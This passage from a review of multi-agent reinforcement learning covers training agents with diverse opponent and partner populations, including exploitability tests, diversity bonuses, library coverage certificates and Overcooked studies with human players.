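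Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, avoided this problem by training every opponent for as many steps as the main agent. Their opponents differed only in their random seeds. They trained each main agent for 25 million steps, froze it, and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

In laser tag, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore an agent trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outscore one trained with 80 opponents. The number of steps generally rose as the population grew from 20 opponents to 80, though the results were noisy and each increase helped less. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too, on average. Attackers' average scores against the self-play agents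 fell after about 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable attacker training.

In their second game, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and tries to stay near it, while an aggressor does not know and tries to keep the defender away. Attackers succeeded only after the researchers let the players send each other signals that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but they could confuse self-play agents. Training with two opponents made the aggressor much more robust than self-play did, and training with 16 was no better than with two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a handful of high-level strategies, while laser tag allows many more variations. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training made them as different as possible.

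### Generating opponents that differ on purpose

Other researchers have generated deliberately diverse opponents, but they mostly test the agents trained against them on ordinary unfamiliar opponents rather than newly trained attackers.

Different random seeds add little variety when the payoffs steer nearly every run to the same solution, so one approach is to change the reward. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, start from Stag Hunt, where two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Both earn 4 if they hunt the stag together and 1 if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, the other earns 3 and the stag hunter suffers a large loss. When that loss is 100, their theorem implies that ordinary training from a random start finds the stag solution at most 2% of the time, so ten runs with different seeds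 have at most an 18% chance of finding it. If each run instead trains on four payoffs drawn at random between −1 and 1, the chance over ten runs is at least 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

Tang and colleagues then trained agents with memory against the policies they had found. One test used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Two players hunt better together, but the larger one can eat the smaller. The agent trained with one cooperative and one competitive policy, then played against two others, one of which replaced the other halfway through the game. When a competitive opponent replaced a cooperative one, the agent scored 0.7 in the second half, compared with 0.8 for a specialist in competing and −0.2 for a specialist in cooperating. After the opposite switch, it scored 2.5, compared with 1.1 for the competing specialist and 3.6 for the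 cooperating one. The agent had learned to respond to its opponent, but the test opponents were only mildly unfamiliar because they came from the same reward settings as the training ones.

Another approach, *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), compares whole trajectories. It samples games from two opponents and rates the similarity of each pair of games from 0 to 1. To measure how different the opponents are, it adds together the average similarity within each opponent's games and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. This difference is zero for identical opponents and at most 2, so unlike a KL divergence it cannot grow until it outweighs the game's reward. Each new opponent earns the game's reward plus a bonus for its difference from the most similar earlier opponent. A separate procedure trains opponents to be hard to exploit by minimising what the agent earns after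 adapting to them.

The agent learns a starting policy that can adapt to a new opponent in three training updates. Wu and colleagues compared this agent with one that learned to adapt in a similar way but trained with hand-written or randomly generated opponents. The table shows average returns in Leduc poker, a small game in which each player has one private card and both share one public card.

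| Test opponent | Generated training opponents | Hand-written or random training opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 |
| Plays according to its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 |
| Plays close to equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.77 |
| Sees both players' cards | −1.15 | −2.93 |

The generated opponents gave better results in every row except the first, where the test opponent probably resembled the random training opponents. In a simple soccer game, performance fell when Wu and colleagues left out either the diversity bonus or the hard-to-exploit opponents.

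They also tried the method in rock-paper-scissors. The starting policy settled near the uniform policy, but not exactly on it, and after three updates it played almost only paper against an opponent who always plays rock. An exactly uniform starting policy adapted much more slowly. The policy with the highest entropy is the safest choice in this game, but it is a poor starting point for exploiting a weak opponent.

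### Varying strength and style together

In their 2025 conference paper *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, Jing, Li and colleagues treat strength and style as separate kinds of variety. They use "opponent" for partners too, and one of their three games, Overcooked, is cooperative.

Their method trains six policies over 25 rounds. To increase strength, it uses population-based training, replacing the weakest policy with a copy of the strongest. To vary style, a classifier learns to guess which of the six policies is playing from what that policy has seen and done so far. At each step, policy k earns a bonus equal to the rise in the log-probability that the classifier gives to the right answer:

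ln q(k|hₜ) − ln q(k|hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the history up to step t. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the log-probability of the right answer given the whole trajectory.

If the classifier is perfect, the average of this quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the six policies' trajectories, minus ln 6. An imperfect classifier lowers the average by the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the classifier's, which is never negative. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the trajectory divergence. Jing and colleagues state that the bound is exact when the classifier is perfect. This leaves out the ln 6, but a constant doesn't affect training.

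The 25 rounds produce 150 policies. Jing and colleagues train a best response to each policy and rank the policies by how much each earns against its best response. They then take 30 policies at equal intervals along the ranking, so the final agent meets weak opponents as well as strong ones.

The agents played against unseen opponents at three levels of strength and switched to a new one every ten episodes. Agents trained with the method's 30 opponents generally did better than agents trained with 30 scripted opponents or with opponents from 30 self-play runs. Removing either the strength objective or the style bonus generally made the results worse. Enlarging the training set from 6 opponents to 42 generally helped, but in the predator-prey game some agents got worse as the set grew.

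In training, several agents that explicitly modelled their opponents did better than an agent that simply imitated best responses, but they often did worse than that agent with unseen opponents. Opponent models can evidently overfit to the population too. The experiments by Jing and colleagues support varying both strength and style, but they do not show whether trajectory divergence works better than population entropy, because they include no comparison with MEP. All the test opponents had fixed policies, and Jing and colleagues expect their agents to struggle against opponents that keep learning.

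### MEP adapted to opponents

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) uses a modified form of MEP to generate opponents for a foraging game and a predator-prey game. MEP's original bonus depends on the mean policy of the whole population, including the member in training. The modified method trains the opponents one after another and gives each a bonus for the divergence between its action probabilities and the mean policy of the opponents trained before it.

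If this is the KL divergence from the new policy to the mean, the modified bonus equals the original one minus the new policy's own entropy, for a given mean policy. Suppose the population already contains the rock player and the paper player from the earlier examples. The unweighted bonuses for a third policy are:

| Third policy | Original bonus | Modified bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the rock player | 0.949 | 0.310 |
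| Uniform | 1.300 | 0.201 |
| Scissors player (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.002 | 1.363 |
| Always scissors | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The modified bonus gives little reward for random play, so it should avoid the nearly random populations that Zhao and colleagues' method produced in Counter Circuit at high weights. It still rewards a copy of an existing member, because the copy differs from the mean. It also has no upper limit, since the mean no longer includes the policy that is training. The first opponent gets no diversity bonus, and earlier opponents never adjust to later ones.

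The researchers created three sets of opponents for each game, one each with no, low and high diversity. The weights on the bonus for low and high diversity were 0.0005 and 0.001 in the foraging game and 0.005 and 0.01 in the predator-prey game. They compared five ways of training the final agent. One had no opponent model, while their own method combined several predictions, such as the opponent's next action and the agent's own future reward. All five generally did worse with opponents they had not trained with. The gaps between the methods tended to widen as diversity increased, and the researchers' own method had its clearest lead at high diversity.

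These results suggest that recognising an opponent matters more when opponents vary more, which fits the failure of a single receiver with many senders in the signalling game. They do not show that diverse training opponents produce a better agent, because the bonus also shaped the test opponents, so the agents trained with the most varied opponents were also tested against the most varied ones. Testing this would require agents trained at different levels of diversity to face the same opponents.

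In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, two probabilities describe the second player's strategy, namely how often it bluffs with the lowest card and how often it calls a bet with the middle one. To choose opponents by the response they require, the researchers divided the possible pairs into regions where the same counter-strategy wins. They picked six pairs for the training opponents and then one at random from each region for the unseen opponents. This is close to the idea behind a minimum coverage set, and it is feasible because the strategy space has only two dimensions.

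Dropping the reward for a policy's own randomness may do little harm. Kruger's (2023) master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand, *A fully-decentralised general-sum approach for multi-agent reinforcement learning using minimal modelling*, penalised entropy instead of rewarding it, which pushed agents towards deterministic play. Other agents' changing behaviour provided the exploration that an entropy bonus normally supplies. This did at least as well as the usual entropy bonus across five cooperative and competitive environments, though Kruger notes that position bias was still a considerable problem in the competitive case. The result counts against the assumption that learning agents need an entropy bonus of their own, but not against MEP's objective, because a population of deterministic specialists can still have a high population entropy.

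### How far an opponent lies from a library

None of the experiments above measures how well a population represents the opponents it will meet. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) measure this for a library of strategies in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*. (This Nguyen is not the Nguyen of the experiments on predictable partners.) Their learner models an opponent as a mixture of library strategies, where the opponent picks one strategy before each game and follows it to the end. The set of these mixtures is the library's policy hull.

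Let p be the probabilities of everything a learner might observe in one play against the opponent, if the learner acts at random. Let q_w be the same probabilities when the opponent is a library mixture with weights w. The distance to the library is the smallest value of KL(p‖q_w) over all weights, which is the direction that measures coverage. A computer search can find good weights, but the search alone doesn't prove that there are no better ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound, or certificate, that holds for any weights w:

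smallest divergence ≥ KL(p‖q_w) + 1 − maxₘ Σⱼ p(j) qₘ(j)/q_w(j),

where j runs over the possible observations and qₘ belongs to library member m. The divergence is a convex function of the weights, so it never falls below its tangent plane at w. The sum for member m measures how quickly the divergence would fall if weight moved to that member. When no sum exceeds 1, moving weight cannot help, and the weights are already the best possible.

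For example, suppose a library contains the rock player and the paper player, and the opponent is the scissors player. With all the weight on the rock player, the divergence is 1.456 and the sums are 1 and 1.613, so the lower bound is 0.843. Because this bound is above zero, no mixture matches the opponent. With equal weights, the divergence is 1.363 and both sums are 1, so the exact distance is 1.363.

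Nguyen and colleagues used libraries of 48 strategies in Leduc poker and 60 in each of two versions of Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game. They generated 60 opponents by choosing random action probabilities in every situation the opponent can distinguish, and used the certificate to show that all 60 lay outside the library's mixtures. The distances were at least 0.236 nats in Leduc poker, 0.651 in the small negotiation game and 0.948 in the large one. At 0.236 nats per hand, an observer would need at most about 13 hands, on average, to reach 20 to 1 odds against the opponent playing the closest mixture.

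Random opponents unsurprisingly fall outside the mixtures of library strategies. A Leduc strategy sets 1,092 action probabilities in 468 situations, and the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so 624 can be chosen freely. Not all of these affect what the learner sees, but mixtures of 48 strategies can vary in at most 47 independent directions. The libraries miss these opponents' behaviour even though every library strategy gives every legal action a positive probability.

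The researchers then measured how much payoff a learner loses by responding to its model of the opponent instead of the opponent's real strategy. They divided this loss by the loss from assuming that the opponent acts at random, so a score of 1 means the model is no better than that assumption. Against opponents outside the mixtures, the library methods scored about 1 or worse however much data they had, up to 46,800 hands in Leduc poker. With the largest amount of data, a method that estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly, without a library, scored between 0.021 and 0.058 across the three games.

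A library works very well for the opponents it does cover. Against opponents who played library strategies or mixtures of them, the mixture method scored below 0.01 once it had seen as many plays as the opponent had situations, which is 468 hands in Leduc poker. The methods without a library did not match this even with 100 times as much data. Another library method, which assumes the opponent always uses the same library strategy, stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 against opponents who switched strategies from hand to hand.

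Nguyen and colleagues used predefined libraries not built by maximising entropy, and few real opponents would choose their probabilities at random. The study's figures therefore do not show how many realistic opponents an MEP population would miss. However, the certificate works for a library from any source, so it could measure the coverage of an MEP population in any game small enough to list everything the learner might observe.

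## Studies with human players

Nearly all studies with human players use versions of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Researchers cannot list everything a person might do in the game, so they test how well a population prepares an agent for people by recruiting players to cook with the agent and counting the soups they deliver. The studies differ in which training partners they compare and in whether their design can show why one agent did better than another.

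### The MEP trial

Zhao and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They followed the procedure of Carroll and colleagues, used the same five kitchens and paired each person with only one kind of agent (a between-subjects design). Averaged over the kitchens, MEP's agent scored higher than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, trajectory diversity, self-play or population-based training, and about as high as two people playing together.

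The self-play and population-based training scores came from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 trial. Zhao and colleagues consider these scores compatible with their own because the procedure was the same. But the players were different people, recruited at a different time, and they weren't randomly assigned between the old agents and the new ones. If the later players had been more practised or had faster connections, MEP would have looked better for reasons unrelated to its training. The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play and trajectory diversity is safer, because Zhao and colleagues tested those agents themselves. However, the paper gives only a bar chart, with no number of participants and no significance test. The number of participants matters a great deal in a between-subjects trial, because each agent's average depends on who happened to play with it.

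Videos from the trial show MEP's agent doing things the older agents could not. In Coordination Ring, it carried soup in either direction, depending on where the person stood. In Asymmetric Advantages, the older agents only filled pots, while MEP's agent also delivered soup when the person was busy. The longer version of the paper adds that in Counter Circuit, MEP's agent fetched plates and delivered soup instead of only passing onions.

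These examples compare MEP only with self-play and population-based training, so an agent trained with some other varied population might have done the same things. The researchers tested their ablations only with the cloned partner, so the human trial does not show how much of the result came from the entropy reward, the extra practice with difficult partners or the saved beginner agents.

### Weak partners matter to people too

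The trial of Fictitious Co-Play separates the causes better because each participant played with several kinds of agent, so differences in skill between participants largely cancel out. Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online through Prolific. Each person played 20 one-minute games and, after every second game, compared their last two partners.

When paired with people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a group of 32 that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with the imitation model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

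The Fictitious Co-Play agent also beat a version of itself trained without the early and middle snapshots (p < 0.001). Both versions practised with 32 independently trained partners, so their partners had the same range of finished conventions and differed only in their range of skill. The players' behaviour suggests why the range of skill mattered. People stood still for much of the game, which a fully trained agent almost never does. In kitchens with two pots, people used their favourite pot about 57% of the time and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 55.5% of the time, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

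Realistic partners therefore seem to explain more of this result than varied conventions do, provided that realism includes slow and clumsy partners. Training with a single clone of human play was not enough. However, people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the group of 32 (p = 0.003), although the two delivered similar numbers of soups.

### Different actions and incompatible conventions

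Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether differences in action are the right kind of diversity. Their method, CoMeDi, trains each new member to maximise

score with its own copy − α × score with the most compatible earlier member + β × score in mixed play.

The second term alone would encourage the sabotage that Rahman and colleagues warn about, in which a cook ruins the game when its partner makes an unexpected move. Mixed play removes this incentive. For a random number of steps, the actions come from a mixture of matching and mismatched pairs. The matching pair then plays the rest of the game, and only that part counts. A cook that has given up because of an unexpected move therefore loses points when it plays with its own copy.

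Twenty-five people played in Coordination Ring with four agents. The last row gives the average score with an expert human partner.

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |
| Agent from a population rewarded for different actions | 2.24 |
| Agent from CoMeDi without mixed play | 2.48 |
| Agent from CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |

CoMeDi's agent beat the other three agents (p < 0.001) and narrowly beat the expert human (p = 0.045). It also got the best ratings on every question. One player wrote that it "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future".

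The three population-trained agents learned in the same way, by playing with copies of themselves while imitating every member of their population, so the populations account for the differences between them. The second row comes closest of any of these trials to isolating action-level diversity. That population's reward depends on the KL divergence between members' action probabilities through the term exp(−KL), which stays between 0 and 1, so the reward can't grow without limit as population diversity can. Training with this population still raised the score by only 0.16 over self-play. The trial did not include MEP and used only one kitchen, so it isn't conclusive, but the result supports the view that different actions often don't amount to different ways of cooperating.

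Sarkar and colleagues then used a classifier to find which of CoMeDi's eight conventions each moment of play resembled. It matched 2,349 of 5,000 moments to one convention with a probability above 50%. Half of those matched the first convention, which is plain self-play, a quarter matched the third and 15% the eighth. Three conventions never appeared. Twenty of the 25 players followed the first convention more than any other, yet the self-play agent scored lowest. No player kept to one convention throughout, so much of CoMeDi's advantage probably came from coping when people departed from the usual convention. The players in this analysis were playing with CoMeDi's agent, which may have led them towards the first convention.

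### Generated partners and adaptation during play

In 2024, Liang, Chen and colleagues proposed GAMMA, a method for generating more partners from an existing population. It records games played by the members and trains a generative model on them. The model compresses a stretch of play into a short list of numbers and learns to reproduce the player's actions from that list. New lists produce new partners, many of them intermediate between existing members.

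*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses the same kind of model but adds a way to recognise the partner. Its method, TALENTS, sorts the lists into clusters, each standing for a style of play, and trains a final agent that knows which cluster its partner comes from. With a new partner, the agent has to infer the cluster:

1. Each cluster predicts the partner's next action.
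2. Clusters that gave the actual action a low probability lose weight.
3. The agent shares a small fraction of the total weight equally among all clusters.
4. It responds to the cluster with the most weight.

The sharing step lets the agent revise its estimate of a player's style. Suppose one style uses the top pot 90% of the time and another uses it 10% of the time. After ten visits to the top pot, ordinary updating puts the odds at about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the first style, and ten visits to the bottom pot would be needed to bring them back to even. If the agent shares 1% of the weight among the styles at each step, the odds never exceed 199 to 1, and three visits to the bottom pot are enough to change its response.

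The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute rounds in one kitchen, with TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary final agent trained on a population. TALENTS scored higher than the other two agents (p < 0.05). People rated it above the ordinary agent for fluency and trust, but not significantly above GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and those who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply that about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings remained.

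TALENTS and GAMMA learn from the same recorded games, so adaptability is the most likely explanation for the difference in score. Tests with simulated partners in an open kitchen also support this explanation. The ordinary agent scored 427 with a Fictitious Co-Play population and 437 with an MEP population, while TALENTS scored 710 and 721. In Forced Coordination, however, the ordinary agent beat TALENTS with every population.

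The researchers claim that, with a truly new partner, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the closest style in training. This claim is too strong, because the theorem behind it limits errors in predicting actions, not losses in score. Two partners can act almost alike and still require different responses, as in the earlier example of passing a hot dish.

### MEP as a baseline with people

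A May 2026 trial in *Beyond Partner Diversity* compared MEP with two newer methods, GAMMA and the paper's own. The paper's method rewards agents for actions that prompt useful responses from teammates and steers the team towards patterns that scored well in training. Ten people each played with one agent, and another 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Everyone played in three kitchens with each method.

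| Setting | MEP | GAMMA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline kitchen, one person | 217.0 | 173.7 | 251.4 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 435.1 | 423.0 | 479.1 |

In these two settings, the new method scored significantly higher than both baselines. The other eight of the 12 planned comparisons showed no significant difference. A soup is worth 34 points in this version, including the points for its onions and for lifting it from the pot, so the lead over MEP was about one soup per game. In the Pipeline kitchen, all ten people scored higher with the new method than with GAMMA, which gave a p-value of 0.0039, the smallest the test can produce with that many people.

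The new method's population also trains with an MEP-style entropy bonus, at the usual weight of 0.01, so the trial tests what to add to that bonus and is not evidence against it. The researchers also chose training partners with equal probability, so the MEP agent lacked the extra practice with difficult partners that Zhao and colleagues found useful.

MEP scored higher than GAMMA in both rows of the table, although GAMMA had done better on average with language models as partners. The researchers did not test this difference, and the table covers only two settings, but the result is a reason to be careful about using language models in place of human partners.

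### Can a population cover what people do?

To support the use of diverse populations, Zhao and colleagues argue that, in the extreme case, an agent that can coordinate with an infinite set of different partners can also work with people. But an infinite set can still leave out the ways some people play. For example, it could contain infinitely many cooks who differ only in how long they pause, all of whom go clockwise.

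*Beyond Partner Diversity* makes the broader objection that no simulation can cover human behaviour exhaustively. This is surely right if coverage means having a near-copy of each person, which is what the ε-closeness guarantee requires. The reply, as with minimum coverage sets, is that a population needs to contain only the partners that teach the responses people call for. Sarkar and colleagues define coverage in this spirit, as the average over people h of

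maxₖ J(πₖ, h),

the score that h gets with the best-matching member of the population. Adding a new member π raises this average by at least

p × [J(π, π) − maxₖ J(π, πₖ)],

where p is the share of people who play like π. If 15% of people go anticlockwise, and they score 100 with a matching partner but 20 with any existing member, an anticlockwise member adds at least 0.15 × 80 = 12 points. For a convention that nobody uses, this guaranteed gain is zero, however unusual the convention is.

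The reply works well for small kitchens, where people mostly need a partner who can use either pot, go round either way and take over an undone job. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need unrealistically large populations. The formula is also hard to apply, because p is unknown without human data. Sarkar and colleagues leave p out of their training objective, which may be why three of their eight conventions matched nobody. Generative models don't solve this problem if they learn only from simulated players. The TALENTS researchers acknowledge that their agent can generalise only to partners who behave much like those in its training data.

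People also change their behaviour in response to their partner, so there is no fixed list of human policies to cover. The score omits some of what people want, as their preference for the clone-trained agent showed. An agent could learn every response needed for a high score by training with a population and still be a partner that people dislike.

### What short paid games can show

These games are a fair test of zero-shot coordination, which is coordination between partners meeting for the first time. The players are real people who have not practised with the agent, and random assignment or repeated comparisons can show which agent works better with them.

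Strouse and colleagues paid players ten cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 exceeded the base payment of $4. The bonus narrows the behaviour seen in the games, because players who would rather experiment or let the other cook do all the work have a reason not to. High scores in such a trial are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle people with their own aims.

The pace of the game also matters. In the Fictitious Co-Play trial, the game kept running while people thought, so they often stood still. In the trial with MEP and GAMMA, the game waited until every player had chosen an action, which removes these pauses. The TALENTS trial slowed its agents to human speed. Practice with weak or motionless partners may therefore help less in some trials than in others.

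On average, people spent about four minutes with each kind of agent in the Fictitious Co-Play trial and four in the TALENTS trial. That is too short to show whether a person and an agent settle into a shared routine, or whether a person comes to trust an agent after working with it for a week. All of these trials were cooperative, so none tested whether a population trained for entropy prepares an agent for a human opponent, who would look for its weaknesses.
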